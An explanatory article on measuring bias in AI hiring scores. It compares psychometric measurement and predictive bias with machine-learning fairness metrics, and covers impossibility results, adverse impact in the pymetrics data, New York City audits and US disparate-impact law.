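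One of their examples uses only suitable people, whose ability is either 1 or 2. Scores equal ability plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. The chance of failing is 16% for someone at 1 and 2% for someone at 2, regardless of group. In the lower group, 80% of people are at 1 and 20% are at 2, so the overall rate of wrong rejections is

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 13%

In the higher group the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 5%. Suitable people in the lower group fail more often because more of them are close to the cut-off, where a little bad luck is enough to fail them.

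If the groups differ only in their average, an employer would wrongly reject a larger share of the suitable applicants from the group with the lower average, and a larger share of the people it hired from that group would be unsuitable. Unsuitable applicants from that group would also be more likely to fail, and applicants from that group who failed would be more likely to be unsuitable.

To estimate the size of these differences, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equal-sized groups one standard deviation apart, with the top 5% or 25% of scores passing. Suitable people in the higher group were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to pass than suitable people in the lower group. The share of successful applicants who were suitable differed between the groups by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. The relevant reliability is that among applicants, which can be lower than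 the published figure. A test with a reliability of 0.8 in the general population has a reliability of 0.67 among applicants whose variance in ability is half as large, if the error variance stays the same.

Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, found that the original paper had reversed two inequalities for groups with different variances, but that its main conclusion still held. They also showed that the conflict does not require normal distributions or a straight-line relation between ability and score, and compared it with a later result about fairness metrics in machine learning.

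### Which property should come first?

The 1999 edition of the *Standards* reported a "broadly accepted definition" under which a test with equal regression lines had no bias. In 2000 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, relying on this kind of evidence, called the issue of test bias "scientifically dead". Borsboom's 2006 article attacked this reasoning, and Millsap's theorem shows that equal lines do not prove a test unbiased. The 2014 *Standards*, as quoted by Aguinis and Culpepper, uses the narrower term "predictive bias" for differences between the lines. Even with clearer terms, an employer still has to decide what to do when a score is free of one kind of bias but not the other.

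The best argument for putting measurement first is that two equally able applicants should have the same chance, which equal regression lines do not guarantee. Meredith, in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness in employment testing requires strict invariance. Borsboom and colleagues add that the regression can support opposite conclusions from the same data. In the simplest case above, with equal error variances, among people who score 1, those in group 2 perform 0.10 worse than those in group 1, so the test seems to favour group 2. But among people whose performance is 1, those in group 2 scored 0.10 lower, so the test seems to penalise group 2. Borsboom and colleagues also object that predictive bias depends on which outcome the analyst chooses and when it is recorded.

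Defenders of the regression can reply that nobody observes the construct, so a finding of measurement invariance depends on a statistical model that may be wrong. Performance records can be wrong too, but an employer can compare them with predictions even when an AI score has no named construct.

The main argument for putting prediction first is that employers use a hiring score to predict how people will work, and a rule that is systematically wrong about a group gives them bad information. Aguinis and Culpepper go further and argue that selecting applicants when there is predictive bias violates equal treatment and equal opportunity. In the simplest case, applicants from group 1 could agree, since they can lose a job to someone from group 2 with a slightly higher score but lower expected performance.

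However, correcting that error would mean requiring applicants from group 2 to score 0.125 points higher for the same job. Borsboom and colleagues quote Wainer's objection that a selection test is a contest, in which people with the same score should get the same result. A doctor making a diagnosis, by contrast, may use what is known about the patient's group, because the only aim is accuracy. US employment law also forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex.

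Wainer's argument is convincing for decisions about individuals, and it gives applicants good reason to care more about measurement than prediction. An employer estimating how many new employees will need extra training has more reason to care about prediction. Borsboom and colleagues admit that choosing measurement also has a drawback. If more of the people hired from one group turn out to be unsuitable, their coworkers may become prejudiced against the whole group, including the members who do well.

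A more reliable score reduces both the gap between the regression lines and the differences in error rates, without treating anyone differently because of their group. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to everyone who scores near the cut-off, where most wrong decisions occur. They call this the "dog bone" method because a plot of scores against ability becomes narrow in the middle. An employer that scores applicants on a set of games could ask those with borderline scores to play again on another day.

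## How the two biases correspond to fairness metrics

Psychologists check a hiring score for measurement bias and predictive bias, while computer scientists usually check it with fairness metrics, which are formulas for comparing a model's scores or decisions across subgroups. The main metrics are demographic parity, separation and sufficiency. Each resembles an older idea from psychological testing but does not match it exactly, so a vendor's score can meet a fairness metric and still be biased by a psychologist's definition.

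### The main metrics

A hypothetical employer gives an assessment to 100 applicants from each of two groups, then hires all 200 for a trial to see who does the job well.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Do the job well | 50 | 30 |
| Passed the assessment and do the job well | 30 | 18 |
| Passed the assessment but do the job badly | 10 | 6 |

In the formulas below, X is the score, D is the decision (1 for a pass), Y is the recorded outcome (1 for good performance) and g is the subgroup.

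Demographic parity requires equal pass rates:

P(D = 1 | g) = P(D = 1)

The assessment fails this condition, since 40% of group 1 and 24% of group 2 passed.

Separation requires that people with the same recorded outcome have the same distribution of scores in every subgroup:

P(X | Y, g) = P(X | Y)

For pass-or-fail decisions, separation becomes equalized odds, a condition from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Good performers must have the same pass rate in every group, and so must poor performers. A looser version, equal opportunity, covers only the good performers:

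P(D = 1 | Y = 1, g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1)

In the example, 60% of good performers passed in each group, so equal opportunity holds, but equalized odds does not, because 20% of group 1's poor performers passed (10 of 50) and only 9% of group 2's did (6 of 70). *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equalized odds has the advantage of allowing perfect decisions when groups perform differently. Passing only the 50 good performers in group 1 and the 30 in group 2 would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity.

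Sufficiency reverses the roles of score and outcome. People with the same score must have the same distribution of outcomes in every subgroup:

P(Y | X, g) = P(Y | X)

Its usual form, calibration by group, also requires the score to be an accurate probability, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 do well in each group. Predictive parity considers only the people who pass:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, g) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1)

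This holds in the example, since 75% of the people who passed do well in both groups (30 of 40 and 18 of 24).

Authors use different names for these conditions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equalized odds "error rate balance" and uses "calibration" to mean sufficiency, without requiring the score to be a probability.

### How closely the metrics match the two biases

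| Fairness metric | Nearest idea in testing | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fairness as equal outcomes | Legal comparisons of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, tolerate some difference |
| Separation, including equalized odds | No measurement bias | Separation compares people with the same recorded outcome, not the same level of the construct |
| Equal opportunity | No measurement bias, among good performers only | It also depends on the cut-off |
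| Sufficiency, including calibration by group | No predictive bias | The regression compares average outcomes, but sufficiency covers the whole distribution |
| Predictive parity | No predictive bias, among people who pass | It also depends on the cut-off and on how far above it people score |

A test with no predictive bias satisfies a weaker form of sufficiency, which compares only the groups' average performance at each score. Suppose that people who score 60 get an average performance rating of 3 in both groups. In group 1 they all get 3, while in group 2 half get 2 and half get 4. The Cleary regression finds no bias at that score. But if the employer counts a rating of 4 as good performance, the probability of good performance at that score is 0% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, so sufficiency fails.

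When the outcome has only two values, its average is the probability of success, so this difference disappears. Chouldechova, whose outcome is whether a defendant reoffends, can therefore equate calibration with the absence of predictive bias. The usual regression also assumes a straight line, so it can miss a difference between two curves. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Cleary's condition and sufficiency are equivalent when scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution.

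Separation has the same form as measurement invariance, with the recorded outcome in place of the construct. How much this substitution matters depends on the outcome. Tay and colleagues make the same substitution, but their recorded value measures the quality that the software should be scoring. If that measurement is good, separation is a reasonable test for measurement bias. A later appraisal also depends on training, health, luck and the manager, so people with equal appraisals may differ in the quality itself, and an accurate score will reflect that difference.

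Demographic parity corresponds to the meaning of fairness that SIOP's *Principles* rejects. Hickman and colleagues point out that people in other fields often call any difference between groups' averages "bias", and that many methods of "debiasing" a model aim to remove such differences. A vendor can therefore call a model debiased without testing it for measurement bias or predictive bias.

### Equal prediction lines but unequal scores

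Suppose that scores and performance have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Group 1 averages 0 on both. Group 2 averages 0.5 lower on performance and 1.0 lower on the score. Because the standard deviations are equal, the slope of each regression line equals the correlation, and each line passes through its group's averages:

Group 1: performance = 0.5X

Group 2: performance = −0.5 + 0.5(X + 1.0) = 0.5X

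The lines coincide, so the score has no predictive bias. If scores and performance are normally distributed, sufficiency holds as well.

Now reverse the regression and predict the score from performance (Y):

Group 1: score = 0.5Y

Group 2: score = −1.0 + 0.5(Y + 0.5) = 0.5Y − 0.75

Among people who perform equally well, those in group 2 score 0.75 lower on average, which is a large violation of separation. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* calls this reversed check the "converse Cleary criterion" and notes that researchers in both testing and machine learning have largely overlooked it.

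To see the effect on decisions, suppose that the employer passes everyone who scores above 0 and counts performance above 0 as good.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 50% | 31% |
| Applicants who pass | 50% | 16% |
| Good performers who pass | 67% | 32% |
| Poor performers who pass | 33% | 9% |
| People who pass and do well, as a share of all who pass | 67% | 61% |

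A good performer from group 2 is less than half as likely to be selected as one from group 1, even though the score predicts both groups' performance equally well. The last row shows that predictive parity also fails, but by less. At any given score, the two groups are equally likely to perform well, but a larger share of group 2's selected applicants are only just above the cut-off. Chouldechova describes how a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off.

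The gap of 0.75 may or may not be measurement bias. The score could perfectly measure technical knowledge, on which group 2 averages 1.0 lower, while performance equals half of knowledge plus other influences that are the same in both groups. In that case the score has no measurement bias.

The other possibility is that recorded performance perfectly reflects the skill that the software should be scoring, and the software takes 0.75 points off everyone in group 2 because of their accents. That would be severe measurement bias. With normal distributions, both explanations produce the same pattern of scores, outcomes and error rates, so no metric calculated from those data can distinguish them. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* recounts how Hardt, Price and Srebro reached a similar conclusion by comparing two causal models of their own. The employer would need other evidence, such as an experiment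 in which actors give the same answers in different accents.

### The selection models of the 1970s

Psychologists had worked out most of these conditions by 1976. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination in the United States, researchers tried to express fair selection in formulas. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed on the job unequal chances of being hired. Cleary's regression soon followed. Critics objected that it ignored how error rates differ when groups differ in performance.

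Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that each group's pass rate should be proportional to the share of its members who would succeed. In the same year, Einhorn and Bass required people at the cut-off to have the same chance of success in every group. Under Nancy Cole's 1973 model, people who would succeed must have the same pass rate in every group, a condition now called equal opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity, also in 1973, but did not advocate it. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered conditions equivalent to equalized odds and to sufficiency for pass-or-fail decisions, but advocated neither.

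The choice of model can greatly change the result. In the last example, suppose the employer keeps group 1's cut-off at 0, so half the group passes, and sets group 2's cut-off to satisfy each model in turn.

| Model | What has to be equal across groups | Group 2's cut-off | Group 2's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linn | Success rate among people who pass | 0.30 | 10% |
| Einhorn and Bass | Chance of success at the cut-off | 0 | 16% |
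| Thorndike | Pass rate divided by share who would succeed | −0.50 | 31% |
| Cole | Pass rate among people who would succeed | −0.82 | 43% |
| Demographic parity | Pass rate | −1.00 | 50% |

Cole's model passes more than four times as many people from group 2 as Linn's, with the same test and applicants. Since US law forbids such separate cut-offs, an American employer would have to look for a different test.

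In 1971, Richard Darlington showed how the definitions relate to one another by stating them as correlations. If the standard deviations are equal within groups, each definition can also be stated as the score gap it requires between groups. Let d be the gap in performance and r the correlation between score and performance within each group. A score with no predictive bias must have a gap of d/r. Darlington's version of Thorndike's model requires a gap of d, a version of separation requires rd, and his version of demographic parity requires zero. If d and r are both 0.5, the four gaps are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

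The first and third conditions move further apart as the test becomes less accurate. If r falls to 0.25, a score without predictive bias must have a gap of 2.0, and a score that satisfies separation must have one of 0.125. An employer who checks only for predictive bias may therefore accept a weak test with a very large gap between groups. Thorndike's condition lies between the two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

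By the mid-1970s several of these researchers had concluded that the choice between models depended on values, which the formulas left implicit. Petersen and Novick wanted decision-makers to state how much they valued each kind of correct and incorrect decision, including any benefit from reducing disadvantage, and then maximise the expected total value. Work on new definitions largely stopped after 1976. In 2001 Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test was fair. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at several of the same formulas.

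### Why the conditions conflict

In the first example, with 100 applicants per group, the assessment satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but not equalized odds. A different cut-off or a better algorithm could not have satisfied all three without eliminating every wrong pass. Chouldechova explains why with a formula that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

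Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who would do well. PPV is the share of good performers among those who pass, FNR is the share of good performers who fail, and FPR is the share of poor performers who pass. In the example, PPV is 0.75 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives an FPR of 0.20 for group 1 and 0.086 for group 2.

If the employer required an FPR of 20% in both groups and still passed 60% of good performers, 14 of group 2's poor performers would pass along with its 18 good performers. The success rate among group 2's passing applicants would then fall from 75% to 56%. So when base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds are incompatible, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never passes a poor performer.

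Chouldechova's example was the COMPAS risk score, using data in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica had called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be classed as high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both sets of figures were correct. A false positive harms the defendant in court but helps the applicant in hiring, so an employer comparing error rates has to check who gains from each kind of error.

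Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of pass-or-fail decisions. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions. One balance condition requires good performers to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same of poor performers. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

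A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let good performers average y and poor performers average x. Then

py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. For example, average scores of 0.6 for good performers and 0.4 for poor ones satisfy the equation at a base rate of 50%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, they would produce an overall average score of 0.46, overstating the group's chance of success by 16 percentage points.

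Darlington had found the same two exceptions in 1971. He showed that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions conflict unless the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group membership. Millsap's theorem describes a similar conflict for scores that measure a construct.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The conflict can be small when base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 48% and the same PPV and FNR as before, the FPRs are 20% and 18.5%, a difference few employers would notice.

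The base rates in both theorems also come from recorded outcomes. If half of each group does the job well but supervisors record good performance for only 30% of group 2, the conflict comes from the ratings. Before choosing which condition to give up, an employer should find out whether the groups really differ in performance.

### When a model predicts the wrong outcome

A model can satisfy every metric in the table and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose an employer wants good workers but trains a model to predict who will stay for a year. In each group, half of the people do good work and half stay. In group 1, 70% of good workers and 30% of poor workers stay. In group 2, rival firms hire away many good workers, so only 40% of them stay, compared with 60% of poor workers. The model passes 80% of those who would stay and 20% of those who would leave, regardless of group or quality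 of work.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pass | 50% | 50% |
| People who would stay who pass | 80% | 80% |
| People who would leave who pass | 20% | 20% |
| Share of people who pass who would stay | 80% | 80% |
| Good workers who pass | 62% | 44% |

The first four rows satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. But the model rejects most of group 2's good workers, and the employer would not see this in its fairness metrics because it calculated them with the wrong outcome. Coston also points out that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity.

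Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, attribute many algorithmic harms to this kind of mismatch. They distinguish a construct from its operationalization, the data and formulas that developers use to represent it. In the health care case, developers used cost to represent need, and only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra help were Black. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement between two models is poor evidence if both rely on the same flawed substitute.

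Some faults affect individuals without producing a difference between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Purely random scores would satisfy both demographic parity and separation, because they would not depend on anything about the person.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct that people understand in conflicting ways. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe were working from different ideas of fairness. Equalized odds reflects the view that groups should face similar error rates, while predictive parity reflects the view that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Choosing between them is a choice of values, and presenting it as a mathematical question makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

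The same difficulty applies to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Guion's 1966 definition is an early version. Someone has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and Jacobs and Wallach criticise research that assumes a person's true quality is easy to measure.

Their argument about the choice between metrics is convincing, but some disputes over metrics are about facts rather than values, such as whether the gap of 0.75 in the earlier example comes from knowledge or accents, or whether supervisors rate people accurately. Evidence on such questions can change which groups appear disadvantaged, and may even remove the conflict between two metrics.

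### Applying DIF to decisions

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapt the method for finding biased test items to whole decisions. They call the result differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). An analyst needs a decision, a protected characteristic such as race or gender, and what they call a "fair" variable, on which people can legitimately be compared. If W is the fair variable, an algorithm with no DAF satisfies

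P(D = 1 | W, g) = P(D = 1 | W)

Suppose software recommends some applicants, and W is each applicant's score on a supervised work sample. If the software recommends a smaller share of group 2 than of group 1 at every level of W, it has uniform DAF. If it recommends more of group 2's low scorers (30% versus 20%) but fewer of its high scorers (60% versus 80%), the DAF is nonuniform. Suk and Han modify established DIF methods, including the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression, to detect either kind.

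When the fair variable is the recorded outcome, the condition is the same as equalized odds. The analyst can also choose a variable that is available for every applicant, which is useful in hiring because employers have no performance records for the people they reject. For example, an employer could give the work sample to a random selection of applicants and test the software's recommendations before hiring anyone.

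The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of fair variable. If the work sample understates group 2's skill, matching on it has the same problem as matching on a biased total score. If an analyst matches on years of experience instead, software will show DAF whether it penalises a group for something unrelated to experience or correctly reflects a real difference in skill. The analyst still has to explain any difference the method finds between matched people.

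Suk and Han demonstrated the method on decisions about whether American schoolchildren should repeat a year, not on hiring. They later extended it to combinations of characteristics in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024). Combinations matter because software might treat women and men alike on average, and likewise Black and white applicants, but still disadvantage Black women.

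### Several vendors with different metrics

An employer may use one vendor's software to read résumés, another's to rank applicants, and its own cut-off to decide whom to interview. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) that such a system may meet no coherent standard of fairness if each part follows a different standard. In their example, the résumé-reading software does not use protected characteristics, the ranking software is designed for demographic parity, and the employer's cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each party can claim to comply even though the combined system discriminates.

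Suppose, for example, that the first program cannot read 10% of group 1's résumés and 30% of group 2's, because more people in group 2 have foreign qualifications in unfamiliar formats. The ranking software then recommends half of the applications it receives from each group. Its vendor can truthfully report demographic parity, but the system as a whole recommends 45% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. The system also rejects good applicants from group 2 before that vendor has any data about them.

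Sharma and Molamohammadi base their argument on earlier research and legal analysis, not on measurements of working systems, so they do not show how often this occurs. Their main recommendations are still sensible. They recommend that vendors disclose which definition of fairness they use and that auditors test the complete system as well as its parts.

### How well people read fairness metrics

The people who choose hiring software are rarely statisticians, so developers have built dashboards that show them fairness metrics. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one of these dashboards with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed results for an algorithm that suggested vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates, some of whom the researchers had deliberately put at a disadvantage.

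Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and looked for the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic instead of the group. Those who succeeded had spent longer on the task but did not understand the dashboard any better than the others. The dashboard listed the groups with the worst results, so participants could find the answer without knowing what the metrics meant.

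The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Participants' confidence correlated only weakly with their understanding (0.26), and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness metrics (0.51). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Participants had about 17 minutes for the tasks and nothing at stake, so people who use such a dashboard regularly at work might do better.

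Experts can also misinterpret the impact ratio. Verheyden and colleagues define it as a group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most privileged group, so a low value signals possible bias. Yet in their discussion, they describe the belief that a high ratio means fairness as a misunderstanding.

The dashboard compared suggestion rates in two ways, checked whether similar candidates got the same suggestions, and estimated whether a suggestion would change if a candidate's gender or another characteristic were different. The last check can reveal some contamination. But none of the four metrics used any record of how well people did the job, so even a perfect reader could not tell from the dashboard whether the algorithm underpredicted a group's performance.

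## Unequal selection rates and attempts to reduce them

US employment law and most audits of hiring software start from a simple comparison of how many people from each subgroup pass. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one subgroup than for the most selected one. The usual measure of it is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = subgroup's selection rate / most selected subgroup's selection rate

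If an algorithm selects 60% of applicants from group 1 and 45% from group 2, group 2's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

Small samples can produce low ratios by chance, so analysts usually add a significance test. Bommasani and colleagues used

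z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. They counted a difference as adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 45% give a z of 2.1 and meet both conditions. With 40 in each group, the same rates give 1.3, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, rates of 60% and 57% give 4.3, but the ratio is 0.95, so the difference is real and still too small to count.

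### Why the ratio does not measure bias

Suppose a test measures job skill perfectly, and group 2 averages half a standard deviation below group 1. The test has neither measurement bias nor predictive bias. Its impact ratio depends on the employer's cut-off, which is given here in standard deviations from group 1's average.

| Cut-off | Group 1 passes | Group 2 passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
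| −1 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| +1 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

An employer that rejects only the weakest applicants satisfies the four-fifths rule, and a more selective employer using the same test violates it.

A ratio of 1, which demographic parity requires, can also occur when the software is severely biased. Suppose group 2 is more skilled than group 1 by 0.4 standard deviations, and the software subtracts 0.4 from every group 2 score. With a cut-off at group 1's average, half of each group passes. But the software has wrongly rejected the 16% of group 2 whose skill lies between the cut-off and 0.4 above it. Correcting the scores would raise group 2's pass rate to 66% and lower group 1's impact ratio to 0.76, so removing the bias would create adverse impact.

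An employer can calculate the ratio as soon as the first few hundred people have applied, without waiting to see how anyone performs, as the Cleary regression requires. The ratio is a reasonable way to decide which scores to investigate first.

### Adverse impact in the pymetrics data

Bommasani and colleagues pooled the pymetrics applications from all employers and found that the models had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar finding.

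The pooled figure covers 1,746 positions, and no applicant applies to all of them. Pooling can conceal gaps in opposite directions. If one position favours white applicants and another favours Black applicants by the same amount, the pooled rates look equal.

Pooling positions can also create a gap in selection rates when no single position has one. Suppose position A accepts 80% of applicants from every group and position B accepts 20%. Two groups have 100 applicants each. If 80 from group 1 apply to A and 20 to B, and group 2 does the reverse, then 68% of group 1 and 32% of group 2 pass. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 0.47, although the ratio within each position is 1.

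Under the US guidelines, selection is assessed job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position. They excluded positions where too few applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions they could test for adverse impact against Black applicants.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
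| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. With hundreds of positions, some will show a significant difference by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction tightens the threshold so that these false alarms make up, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions. For Black applicants, 82 positions remained, of which perhaps four are false alarms. The correction addresses whether a difference exists, not how large it is. At some of the 82 positions, the long-run ratio might be 0.85, and the observed ratio might have fallen below 0.8 only by chance.

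These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about 26% of that group's total, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of those applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320 of 115,317 applications.

The results also varied by occupation. After correction, 17% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Most of this adverse impact was not visible when positions were grouped by occupation. Architecture and engineering was the only group with an overall ratio below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and it had only eight to ten positions with enough data.

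About 60% of applicants' records do not include race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race or test positions where few applicants reported it. They are right about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions affected could be too low or too high, because the applicants and employers who supply this information may differ from those who do not.

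### What the disparities do not reveal

The disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before clients use it. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them for this purpose during training.

One possible cause of unequal selection rates is that Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish a client's chosen employees from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model therefore gives higher scores to applicants who share the traits that set those employees apart. If the employees are mostly young graduates, the model may favor quick reactions whether or not the job needs them. Any racial group with fewer young graduates among its applicants would then be recommended less often.

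This is only a possibility, because Bommasani and colleagues measured neither the models' validity nor the applicants' ability. Some of the 82 models may have accurately measured a relevant trait on which the applicants for that job differed, while others may have measured something irrelevant. The same uncertainty applies to the 690 positions without adverse impact, where scores may be biased even if pass rates are equal. The researchers also could not tell whether a different model would have served each employer equally well with a smaller gap in pass rates, a question that matters in US law.

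### Rejection by every employer

A biased score does more harm if more than one employer uses it to judge the same applicant. Pymetrics reuses applicants' game results, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one identical model in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined how often the models rejected an applicant everywhere they applied.

Of the applicants who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% (0.418⁴) would be rejected from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's rejection rate, was also well below the observed rates.

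Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. They suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison cannot show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor, because it does not include a measure of applicants' ability. The economists designed their applications to be equally attractive to employers apart from characteristics such as race and age. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak applicants would often be rejected everywhere even if every employer used a different vendor.

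The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers drew only positions that similar applicants had chosen, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### What New York City's audits measure

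New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race, and to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to test whether the score predicts performance.

For tools that give a score instead of a pass or fail, the city's rules compare the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss a large difference at the cut-off an employer uses. On the earlier planning test, where group 1's scores are more spread out, half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio in the audit would be 1. At a cut-off of 60, 16% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 pass, and the ratio is 0.30.

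A vendor can also supply an auditor with records from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's worked example appears to merge these records before calculating the ratios. On the pymetrics data, that method gives the reassuring 0.90 and hides the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately, which would take little extra work because the vendor already has the data. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

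### Proof of job-relatedness in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) and practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another (disparate impact).

A disparate-impact case follows a fixed order that Congress wrote into law in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet the same need with less disparity.

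A low impact ratio is therefore only the start of a case. The employer can defend its selection procedure by showing that it is valid, and the Uniform Guidelines told employers how to study validity. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the Guidelines as both a standard method of proof and a safe harbour, so employers that followed them could expect regulators to accept their evidence.

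The legal procedure does not test for bias in the way psychologists do. A study showing that a score predicts performance across all employees supports the employer's defence, but the score may still underpredict one group's performance. A score that understates the ability of a more able group may never face a disparate-impact challenge, because the groups' pass rates look equal.

### The Uniform Guidelines after 2026

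On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, answered a question from the chair of the EEOC. It concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". It objected that the Guidelines expose employers to liability for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so push them to take race into account.

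The DOJ opinion proposes a much easier standard for employers. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), they would only need to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Applicants would have to prove that a practice was unreasonable, the National Law Review (2026) reported.

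For an AI score, this would shift the burden of producing evidence from the employer to the rejected applicant. The vendor and the employer hold the model, the training data and the performance records. The applicant has none of these, and could rarely show that a score fails to predict performance when the employer has never checked.

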